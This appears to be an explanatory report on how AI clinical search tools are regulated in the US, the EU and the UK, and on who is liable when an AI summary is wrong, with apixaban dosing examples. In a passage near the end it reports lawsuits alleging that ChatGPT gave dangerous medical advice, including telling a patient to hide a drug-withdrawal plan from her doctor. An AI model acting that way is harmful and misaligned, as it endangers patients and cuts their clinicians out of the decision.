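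The guidance mentions AI only in passing and gives no example of an LLM that answers clinicians' questions. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, came closer to stating a position in a television interview that January. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* reports that he said of products that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT or Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion", and that the agency would promote them and guard against major safety concerns. His remarks can't change the law, and a tool that recommends treatment for a described patient arguably does more than provide information.

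In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in which it proposes judging risk by how strongly the software directs an action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes the paper's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice on adjusting a patient's insulin ranks as high-risk even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive.

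For software that counts as a device, the FDA's discussion paper suggests testing the finished product, not just the underlying model. The tests would check whether it adjusts doses for weight and kidney function, whether it answers reworded questions consistently, and whether it sounds too confident when the evidence is disputed. These tests would suit clinical search tools well. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper isn't guidance and doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices. The firm warns that formal policy could take months or years.

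The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing healthcare providers say toolmakers should be responsible for safety and performance because toolmakers are best equipped to evaluate their own products, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Business groups want clear limits on the FDA's reach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

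The FDA has little experience with LLM devices. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, which uses an LLM for the conversation but a fixed protocol to determine the care, under a clinician's supervision. However, MedTech Dive reported after the discussion paper came out that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports could be right if UpDoc had clearance but was not yet on sale.

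### A summary of trials and a dose

The law classifies software functions by their intended use, not by individual questions. But a search tool's text box accepts very different requests. Suppose the physician with the 79-year-old patient types two of them:

- Summarize the trials comparing apixaban with warfarin in people with severe kidney disease.
- What dose of apixaban should I prescribe for a 79-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 2.6 mg/dL?

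The summary fits the exemption fairly easily. The FDA lists software that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers as an exempt function, as long as the clinician can review the basis for its output. For this summary, the clinician would need to know how the tool chose the trials, be able to read them, and see how many patients in them had kidney function as poor as hers.

The dose is harder to classify. Her creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is a single test result, so it meets the inputs condition. But "5 mg twice daily" is a specific treatment output, which normally fails the advice condition. It would avoid enforcement only if no other dose were clinically appropriate.

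The American drug label does point to one dose. It recommends 5 mg twice daily, reduced to 2.5 mg if the patient meets at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or over, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine of 1.5 or more. She meets only the creatinine condition, so her dose is 5 mg twice daily. The FDA also lists recommendations consistent with a drug's approved label as exempt, again subject to independent review. If the tool shows the rule and her three values, the physician can check the answer in under a minute.

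The European label uses a different rule. It recommends 2.5 mg twice daily when creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, is between 15 and 29 mL per minute. By the usual formula for women, hers is

(140 − age) × weight × 0.85 / (72 × creatinine) = (61 × 70 × 0.85) / (72 × 2.6) ≈ 19 mL per minute.

The two labels therefore recommend different doses for the same woman. A tool could cite either one accurately and still omit the disagreement. It would be hard to argue that only one dose is appropriate, so the safest course, legally and clinically, is to show both doses and explain why they differ.

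Whether a tool counts as a device could depend on how urgent the decision is. The FDA's examples of devices include software that recommends an antidote for digoxin poisoning, partly because the decision is time-critical. But the FDA hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical, and emergency physicians use the same search tools as other clinicians.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

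The EU has no equivalent exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if the maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. EU guidance excludes simple search and software that only provides scientific literature or general treatment pathways not directed at individual patients. A tool that only summarizes trials could stay outside the rules, though it is debatable whether writing a new summary is still simple search.

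In Europe, a tool intended to recommend a dose for a described patient would probably be a medical device. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Before a product in any of these classes is sold, it must be reviewed by a notified body, an independent organization that a government has designated to assess devices. The same dose function could therefore require review in Europe but not in the United States.

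The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for AI devices that need a notified body's review. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight, which includes helping users stay aware of automation bias. These duties don't apply yet. The Act set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. They generally wouldn't cover a search tool that isn't a device, although separate rules cover the makers of general-purpose models.

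In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's (MHRA) position is closer to the American one. Its guidance suggests that software may not be a medical device if it only provides information and the professional relies on their own knowledge to decide. Software that calculates a dose, or interprets data that the professional doesn't review, is more likely to be one. But much decision support software has fallen into the lowest risk class, in which makers declare their own compliance. A national commission published recommendations for new rules in September 2026 (MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026)), but they are not law.

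### Hospitals and companies as checkers

Hospitals can review tools that regulators don't. Their approval committees typically include clinicians, information security staff, lawyers and managers, who look at privacy, contracts and how the product fits into the hospital's systems. But the hospitalist survey by Bagla and colleagues showed that clinicians often don't wait for approval.

Hospitals will probably face this decision more often. On 4 December 2026, OpenEvidence offered every US health system free deployment across the organization, including integration with patient records, according to *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026). *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the product can show evidence in the context of a patient's record and that the company will sign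 the privacy contract US law requires. Integration gives hospitals more control than they have over an app on a doctor's phone, but it also moves the product from general questions toward advice about particular patients, where the exemption is harder to apply.

A committee would struggle to test such a tool thoroughly. If it tried 100 questions and found no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the 3/n rule used earlier for fabricated citations. If 500 physicians each asked 37 questions a month, a 3% rate would mean about 555 dangerous answers. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the committee would need about 3,000 questions without a dangerous answer. Experts would have to judge every reply, and an update to the tool could then make the results obsolete.

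The Joint Commission, which accredits most large US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It advises hospitals to set up formal oversight, assess tools before use, train staff, monitor performance and report safety problems. The guidance is voluntary, and following it doesn't certify any product. In England, National Health Service safety standards require both the maker of health software and the organization that deploys it to assess its clinical risks.

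Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write specific rules for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He would neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

Companies also test their own products, but they choose which results to publicize. According to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026), OpenEvidence announced in September 2026 that its Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA, the collection of exam-style questions used in the NYU study. It released three new models for clinicians at the same time. MedQA's multiple-choice questions don't test whether citations support an answer or whether the search missed an important trial.

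### How much regulation is appropriate?

Supporters of light regulation compare these tools to medical textbooks and UpToDate's articles, which regulators don't approve and trained professionals decide whether to follow. Before generative AI, doctors left most of their questions unanswered, so delaying a useful tool could also harm patients. Premarket studies are a poor fit for products that change every few months. Innolitics argues that monitoring after release would catch more failures at lower cost, though this approach would also suit its clients.

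Requiring search tools to get FDA authorization wouldn't necessarily show that they help patients. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that of 1,357 AI devices the agency had authorized, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

But the textbook comparison has limits. Thousands of readers see the same page of a textbook, so there is a good chance that one of them will recognize an error. A search tool writes a new answer for each question, and often only one clinician reads it. The answer may also apply the evidence to a particular patient, which doctors do themselves when they use a textbook.

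The exemption also depends on clinicians being able to review the evidence, and experiments give reason to doubt that access to sources is enough. Critics of the FDA's earlier, stricter approach reasonably asked for evidence of this problem. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), a senator asked the agency what evidence it had reviewed on automation bias and whether it had any reports of harm. More evidence now exists, including the randomized trial of AI-assisted diagnosis in Pakistan. In *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue that the relaxed rules make such research more necessary.

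Congress gave the FDA a way to bring exempt software back under regulation. To do so, the agency must find that using the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must also consider whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice. But makers of exempt software, unlike makers of regulated devices, don't have to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products. The FDA may therefore lack the evidence it needs to use this power, even if a tool is causing harm.

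## Who is legally responsible when a summary is wrong?

In the United States, a clinician who acts on a wrong summary faces the greatest legal risk. A hospital that employs the clinician usually shares the liability. The patient can also sue the company that made the tool, but it is much less clear whether that claim would succeed.

As of early December 2026, there is no known malpractice suit or disciplinary case over a clinician's AI literature search. OpenEvidence and Doximity sued each other over alleged corporate espionage and harassment, not harm to patients, and settled in October (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). Lawyers therefore have to rely on ordinary malpractice law, old cases about books and aviation charts, and a few recent rulings on chatbots.

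### When is a clinician negligent?

A patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes this framework as common to the United States and Germany. Clinicians clearly owe a duty to the patients they treat, so most disputes are about breach and causation.

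Clinicians breach the duty when they fall below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the same situation. American courts traditionally looked at what doctors customarily do. Some now ask what a reasonable physician would do, according to Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* If most doctors act on AI summaries without opening the sources, a doctor who did the same could defend this as customary under the traditional test, but a jury applying the newer test could find the whole profession careless.

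A wrong summary doesn't by itself prove negligence. Textbooks and guidelines also contain errors, and doctors can sometimes reasonably rely on them. Much depends on how easy the error was to catch. A doctor will struggle to justify a dose that contradicts the drug's label, but few colleagues would have noticed that a search had missed a small trial. Kenneth Rashbaum, a New York lawyer who has defended malpractice cases for more than 25 years, told The Hospitalist that relying too heavily on AI suggestions is a pressing legal risk. He gave the example of a clinician who accepts a recommendation without considering whether it suits the patient.

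In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, similarly advised that physicians remain responsible for how they use AI. A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's record, but requires them to review the records the AI creates and tell patients they are using it.

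Judges have had little sympathy for lawyers misled by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers could have discovered this by looking up the decisions. A doctor would have a better excuse if the summary cited a real paper that didn't quite support it, because that error is harder to notice.

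### Can a clinician be liable for not using AI?

In principle, a patient could also sue a clinician for failing to consult a tool. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Physicians Practice (2026) that AI could eventually redefine the standard of care, and that its legal definition may already be changing faster than most physicians realize.

A claim that a clinician was negligent for not using an AI search tool would be hard to win today. The patient would have to show that competent clinicians now routinely use such a tool for that kind of question, and that it would have given the right answer and changed the treatment. It is difficult to prove what the tool would have answered, because it can answer the same question differently a month later. Evidence that the tool performs well on average wouldn't be enough either, because the clinician may have had sound reasons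 to doubt its answer for that patient. But doctors already have a duty to keep their knowledge reasonably current. If a doctor prescribes a drug that a well-known guideline has warned against for years, the patient can base a claim on that duty without mentioning AI.

In 2019, Gerke and fellow law professors Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen argued that the law protects physicians who follow standard care. They concluded that the safest way to use AI, in terms of liability, was as "a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). They saw this as a problem because a tool that only confirms a doctor's plan can do little to improve care. Several clinicians in the Stanford-led study used LLMs in much this way.

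### What do mock jurors think?

Experiments suggest that jurors don't punish doctors simply for following AI advice. However, these experiments tested either a system that recommends a chemotherapy dose or software that reads scans, and none tested literature search.

Tobia and colleagues recruited US adults in March 2020 to read about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new US participants, members of the German public and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose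 opinions often decide malpractice cases.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed advice to give the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the nonstandard dose and gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
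| Rejected the standard dose and gave the nonstandard one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

A clinician who follows a summary that departs from usual practice is in the position described in the second row. Participants judged doctors in that position about as reasonable as those who rejected the same advice and gave the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two ratings statistically equivalent, but their test allowed for a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points in the US sample. That margin is generous, since it exceeds the 0.71 points between US ratings for following and rejecting advice to give the standard dose, a difference the researchers treat as important.

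Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal advantage of accepting AI advice would grow as AI became more common. But among US participants, the gap between accepting and rejecting the standard dose shrank from 1.90 points in the earlier study to 0.71 in the later one. Attitudes may have changed, but the comparison is rough because the two studies recruited through different companies and the later one excluded 1,089 of its 2,291 US participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

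In both studies, the hospital routinely used the AI tool, and participants in the 2020 study learned that it had all the relevant regulatory approvals. A doctor who followed a free app on their own phone might get less sympathy. Participants also heard no expert witnesses and didn't learn whether the doctor had checked the advice.

A radiologist who misses something AI caught could be legally worse off than one who had no AI, warns Michael Bernstein of Brown University in the university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). He and his colleagues had 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI had flagged the brain bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient, according to Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. When AI had missed it too, 50.0% did, according to AZmed's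 *Beyond the Algorithm*. For the lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

Mock jurors were less likely to side with the patient when they were told the AI's error rate. In the brain-bleed case, the share who did so fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Radiology software often has published error rates, but nobody knows how often clinical search tools are wrong in everyday use, so a doctor who rejected a search tool's correct answer would have trouble citing an error rate in their defense.

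The radiologist's workflow also affected blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* describes a later experiment with 282 participants. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after AI had flagged it, 75% blamed the radiologist, but 53% did when the radiologist read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. A physician who records their own plan before consulting a search tool, then notes which source they opened, might also be blamed less, but researchers haven't tested this. Bernstein told Penn State that people's perceptions of AI are changing quickly.

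### When is the hospital liable?

A US hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if the hospital itself did nothing wrong. This rule applies when an employed doctor carelessly relies on an AI summary, just as it does when one carelessly misreads a textbook. Many doctors work in hospitals as independent contractors, for whom hospitals are not automatically liable. But courts often hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed that the doctor was its employee.

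A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled that hospitals must take reasonable care over their equipment, choose competent doctors, oversee the people who practice there and enforce adequate rules for patient care. The duty over equipment could easily extend to software. A patient could argue that the hospital bought a search tool without testing it, ignored reports of dangerous doses or failed to train its staff. Pennsylvania's rule doesn't apply everywhere, and some states recognize narrower duties.

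Aviation offers a partial parallel. In *Aetna Casualty and Surety Company v. Jeppesen Company*, a dispute over a plane crash near Las Vegas, the trial judge considered whether the airline had its own duty to make its pilots aware of changes to the charts they used. An appeals court reversed the judgment, so it is weak authority. But a hospital could face the same question about its clinicians if its search tool starts using a new model or drops a source.

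If a hospital approves a tool, its clinicians can argue more easily that using it was reasonable, but the hospital becomes responsible for having chosen it. Refusing to decide is also risky, because clinicians may use AI without waiting for approval, as most of the hospitalists surveyed by Bagla and colleagues did. A hospital that knows about such use and sets no rules could face a claim for poor oversight. Lawyers could also cite the Joint Commission's voluntary guidance on AI as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

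Bettelheim describes a *JAMA Health Forum* article in which Johns Hopkins researchers note that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to the belief that the human operator controls how the technology is used.

### What do clinicians agree to?

Toolmakers use their terms of service to make clinicians responsible for verification. Under OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (version dated 6 May 2025), users are "solely responsible for evaluating the information obtained from the Services". The company excludes liability for injury and death, caps its total liability at $100 and requires users to bring any claim within a year.

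Other companies have similar terms. EBSCO's *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions* warns clinicians not to rely solely on AI output for clinical decisions and makes them "responsible for all decisions made". Doximity's *Terms of Service* describes AI output as "for informational purposes only". PrescriberPoint, which makes a tool for prescribers, goes further in its *AI Terms of Use Rider* and forbids them to use its AI to provide clinical decision support.

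Such terms can be hard to reconcile with how clinicians use the products. OpenEvidence's terms describe the service as in no way intended "to recommend a particular product or therapy", but physicians in the JAMA study asked most often about treatment. A court could consider the company's marketing and design as well as its terms when deciding what the product was for.

Patients haven't accepted these terms, so the $100 cap applies to a doctor's claim against OpenEvidence but shouldn't limit a patient's. However, another clause requires users to defend the company and cover its costs if someone brings a claim over their use of the service, so if a patient won damages from OpenEvidence, the company could try to recover the money from the doctor. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such one-sided terms, especially where someone has been physically injured, and OpenEvidence limits the cap and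 exclusions to what the law allows. The company may also have changed the terms since 2025, and a hospital that signs its own contract can negotiate different ones.

Disclaimers don't always prevent liability. In *Rite Aid v. Levy-Gray* (2006), a pharmacy gave a patient a leaflet with her antibiotic, doxycycline. The leaflet advised taking the drug with food or milk if it upset her stomach. She followed the advice, but dairy products can interfere with the drug's absorption. The leaflet also included a notice that it did not cover every precaution and was not medical advice for individual problems. Maryland's highest court still upheld a verdict that the pharmacy had broken an express promise about how to take the drug. A search tool's dosing instruction could raise a similar issue, though its reader would normally be a doctor.

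### Is it enough to warn the doctor?

The *learned intermediary* rule usually lets US drug and device makers meet their duty to warn by warning the prescribing clinician instead of the patient. It is based on the idea that the clinician can weigh a product's general risks against a particular patient's needs.

The rule has limits. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (1968), a man sued the maker of a polio vaccine he had received at a mass immunization clinic. Nobody there had weighed the risks for him individually, so the Ninth Circuit decided that the maker had to ensure that warnings reached the people being vaccinated.

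A clinical search tool fits the ordinary rule fairly well, since a clinician reads the answer and decides what to do. If courts apply the rule to such software, the company will argue that it warned the clinician to verify everything. The patient's lawyers can reply that the warning was inadequate. A general notice that AI makes mistakes gives a clinician little idea of where to look for them. If the company knew that its tool often confused the doses for two uses of the same drug, it would probably have to warn clinicians about that specific error or fix it.

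An adequate warning is a defense only against a claim that the company failed to warn. The patient could still argue that the company designed the software badly or failed to test it.

### Is a summary a product or a publication?

Under strict product liability in American law, a company must pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took every possible care. But a person injured by a publication usually has to prove negligence or misrepresentation. Courts are also reluctant to discourage speech, which the First Amendment protects.

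In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co* (1988), a nursing student sued the publisher of a nursing textbook after she consulted it about constipation and injured herself with a hydrogen peroxide enema. The federal district court in Maryland ruled against her. The publisher's editors had commented on the book's structure and clarity but had not written or checked the advice. The judge held that a company publishing an outside author's work has no duty regarding its contents, though it would be liable for what its own employees wrote.

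A toolmaker can't easily use this defense. The company's own software wrote the summary, which makes the company more like an author than a publisher. The judge in *Jones* left the liability of authors unsettled, noting that it would depend on factors such as the intended audience and whether harm was foreseeable. A company that sells treatment summaries to doctors can foresee that a wrong dose might hurt someone.

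In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat a book's ideas as a product and found that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass and suggested might also be compared to "computer software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed."

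Patients' lawyers would quote that remark about software, but the court didn't need it to decide the case, so it doesn't bind later judges. Toolmakers can rely on the rest of the judgment to argue that a summary, like the encyclopedia, consists of words and ideas. But the Ninth Circuit also recognized that publishers can take on a duty to check. It cited an earlier case against the owner of *Good Housekeeping*, which had put its seal of guarantee on a faulty product. A toolmaker that advertises how carefully it checks its answers may take on a similar duty.

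Cases about flight charts are more favorable to patients. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit upheld a jury verdict of $11.63 million against Jeppesen, which turned the US government's tables of landing instructions into charts for pilots. A plane had hit a mountain in Alaska, killing its six crew. Jeppesen's chart accurately reproduced the government's landing procedure, but the families argued that the procedure itself was unsafe. The court reasoned that a manufacturer is liable for a defective part in its product even when someone else made the part. Jeppesen's manual also required staff to research whether procedures were valid and complete.

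*Brocklesby* could apply to a search tool that accurately summarizes a flawed paper. Like Jeppesen, the company behind the tool takes information from others, puts it in a more convenient form and sells or distributes it for use in risky decisions. It can also check for known errors, for example by screening its sources for retractions.

*Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (California Court of Appeal, 1985) is closer to a search that misses an important trial. A jet crashed into a 2,257-foot hill near a New York State airport. Jeppesen's chart omitted that hill and showed a nearby one of 1,991 feet. The plane was flying at about 2,140 feet, high enough to clear the hill on the chart. The pilot had descended below the legal minimum altitude, and the jury put all the negligence on the crew. The appeals court still ordered further proceedings because the jury should have considered strict liability.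 It held that a pilot's foreseeable misuse of the chart would not necessarily defeat the claim, although the crew's fault could reduce the damages.

Patients could make the same argument about clinicians who don't verify summaries. Checking every citation takes so long that a company should expect doctors to skip it. Terms that require verification would help the company show that the doctor was at fault, but might not remove its share of the liability.

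An AI answer differs from a chart in important ways, though. Jeppesen sold identical charts to many pilots, and an earlier ruling quoted in *Fluor* relied on this mass production, which suggests that individually tailored data might not be a product. A search tool writes a new answer to each question, although the software behind it is the same for everyone. A doctor can also usually check the answer against the paper or the drug's label, whereas a pilot flying through cloud can't check a chart by looking out of the window.

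### How have courts treated AI output since 2025?

American judges have begun to treat chatbots as products in some respects. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

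Because of the distinction between design and ideas, the cases about books would weigh against a patient who complained only that a medical summary contained a false statement. The claim would be stronger if it concerned how the software worked, for example if its search ignored the patient's diagnosis or if it had no check against the drug's label.

The same month, in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false story that ChatGPT generated for a journalist. The judge gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings about errors and to the journalist's not having believed the story. Toolmakers could cite the ruling when a clinician had good reason to doubt an answer. But defamation law is about damage to reputation and how readers understand a statement, so the ruling doesn't establish that a warning makes medical software safe.

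Lawsuits over medical advice have so far come from patients who used ChatGPT themselves. *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor* (Bonk, 2026) reports that a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT made dangerous recommendations about a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The suit also accuses the company of practicing medicine without a license, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

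*אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor", ynet, 2026) reports that the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle have also sued OpenAI. They allege that she died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy drug, and that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognizing situations that need urgent attention.

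There are no known rulings on the merits of either suit. Even if the plaintiffs win, the cases will differ from one over a clinician's search because the patient received the chatbot's output directly, not through a doctor.

Toolmakers might also invoke Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. It would probably cover a link to someone else's paper. It is less likely to cover a summary that the company's own software wrote, but courts haven't settled this.

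### How will the EU's new directive change liability?

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly treats software, including AI software, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, though a later update that substantially changes the software may bring it under the new rules.

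Patients will have to prove that the software was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the toolmaker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect or that the law requires, given its foreseeable use. Companies can't contract out of this liability, so a clause like OpenEvidence's $100 cap wouldn't affect a patient's claim. Free tools aren't exempt if a company supplies them as part of its business.

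If a patient presents a plausible case, the directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant material, such as test results or records of how the system produced an answer. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely.

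But the directive doesn't fully settle whether a wrong summary counts as a defect. Its preamble excludes information itself, including the contents of media files and e-books. Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *VI v KRONE* (2021) that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction.

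A toolmaker could compare its summary to that column. The patient would reply that a journalist wrote the column, but the software itself produced the summary, so a dangerous dose in it shows that the software doesn't work safely. The patient's argument seems stronger for a tool built to write medical answers, but courts have not yet decided the question.

While OpenEvidence stays out of the EU, the directive will matter less for it than for its competitors. The directive also leaves negligence by doctors and hospitals to national law.

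### A wrong dose with a real citation

Suppose the physician treating the 79-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation asks a search tool for her dose of apixaban. The tool returns 10 mg twice daily for a week, then 5 mg twice daily, and cites a real trial. That is a standard way to start treating blood clots in the legs or lungs, which the trial's patients had. Neither the American nor the European label recommends 10 mg for atrial fibrillation. The physician prescribes that dose without opening the trial, and she has a serious bleed within the week.

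The physician would have a weak defense. The citation is real, but comparing the dose with the label would have taken under a minute, and a glance at the trial would have shown that it studied a different condition. An expert witness would probably testify that a competent physician checks the dose of a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys. The defense would be better if the trial had studied patients like this one and misreported the dose.

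Her lawyers would still have to prove causation, since apixaban can cause bleeding at the right dose too. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 such patients would have a serious bleed in the first week on the right dose and 5 in 1,000 on the wrong one. The share of bleeds on the wrong dose that are due to the error is

(5 − 2) / 5 = 60%.

This meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If the wrong dose raised the risk only to 3 in 1,000, the share would be a third, and she might lose even though the physician was careless. These figures are invented, and experts would also consider her own medical history.

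If the physician is an employee, the hospital would be liable as well. The patient could also accuse the hospital of choosing the tool badly if it had built the tool into its patient records system and ignored warnings about dosing errors, such as those the Wisconsin researchers published. That claim would be much harder to make if the physician had used a personal account without the hospital's knowledge. The pharmacist who dispensed the drug might also share the blame for not questioning the dose.

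To sue the toolmaker, the patient's lawyers would first need a record of the exact answer the tool gave. The tool might give the right dose if asked again, so they would have to rely on the physician's notes or the company's records. They would argue that the software was badly designed because it matched the drug but not the disease. The company would argue that it had supplied information to a trained professional who had agreed to verify it. An American court could accept either argument.

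If a jury awarded $1 million and assigned 75% of the fault to the physician and 25% to the toolmaker, the toolmaker would owe $250,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. Under terms like OpenEvidence's, the toolmaker could demand that $250,000 from the physician. If a court enforced the clause, the physician and hospital would bear the whole cost. The physician's insurer might refuse to cover the extra $250,000, because malpractice policies often exclude liability that a doctor takes on by contract.

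In an EU country, the patient could recover the full amount from the maker of a tool that reached the market after 9 December 2026 if she proved that the software was defective. The physician's negligence would not reduce her claim against the company, which would have to seek a contribution from the physician under national law.

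## How should responsibility be divided?

The fairest and most practical approach is to hold each party responsible for the errors it could have prevented more easily than anyone else. The toolmaker would then be responsible for an invented reference, and the clinician for prescribing a dose that contradicts the drug's label. This approach works less well when a tool misses an important trial, because sometimes nobody could reasonably have noticed the omission.

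Many people are dissatisfied with existing liability law, but they disagree about who should be liable. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) reports on 761 responses to a UK call for evidence that closed in February 2026. Among patients and members of the public, 75% considered the law unfit for AI, compared with 50% of health professionals. In industry, 62% thought the law had gaps but worked in most cases. Some respondents wanted the clinician to be liable for harm, others the healthcare provider or the manufacturer, and many wanted liability to be shared. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures may not represent the wider groups.

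### Should clinicians answer for everything?

The case for holding the clinician fully responsible is strongest for AI-written clinical documents, such as discharge summaries. Sun and colleagues argued that it was unclear who was accountable for these. Armitage (2025), in *Response to Sun and Colleagues*, replied that a clinician who reviews, edits and approves a document is as accountable for it as if they had written it without AI. The clinician can compare the summary with their own notes and correct any errors.

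Armitage limited this argument to summaries of clinicians' notes and their conversations with patients, and it doesn't apply as easily to literature search. Doctors can check a summary of an appointment against their memory of it, but they have often read none of the trials in a literature summary, so they can't rely on memory to notice an error or a missing trial.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) applies much the same principle to all clinical AI. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) states that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. Physicians who follow AI advice should be able to give a reason. Without one, they may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. Those who reject the advice should record why.

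Holding the physician responsible gives patients one identifiable person who examined them, could have refused the advice and could lose their license. It also treats AI like any other reference. Requiring a reason beyond "the tool recommended it" encourages physicians to check the advice, for example by comparing a dose with the drug's label. But a physician can have a good reason and still be wrong. They might rely on three trials that found less bleeding without knowing about a larger fourth trial that didn't.

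The policy focuses on physicians partly because the boards can discipline them but can't regulate software. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer quoted by Law360, connects the policy with Congress's decision to exempt some decision support software from device regulation, on the basis that the physician still makes the decision. Both the policy and the exemption depend on physicians being able to judge the software's advice. If they can't, neither the regulator nor the physician provides an effective check.

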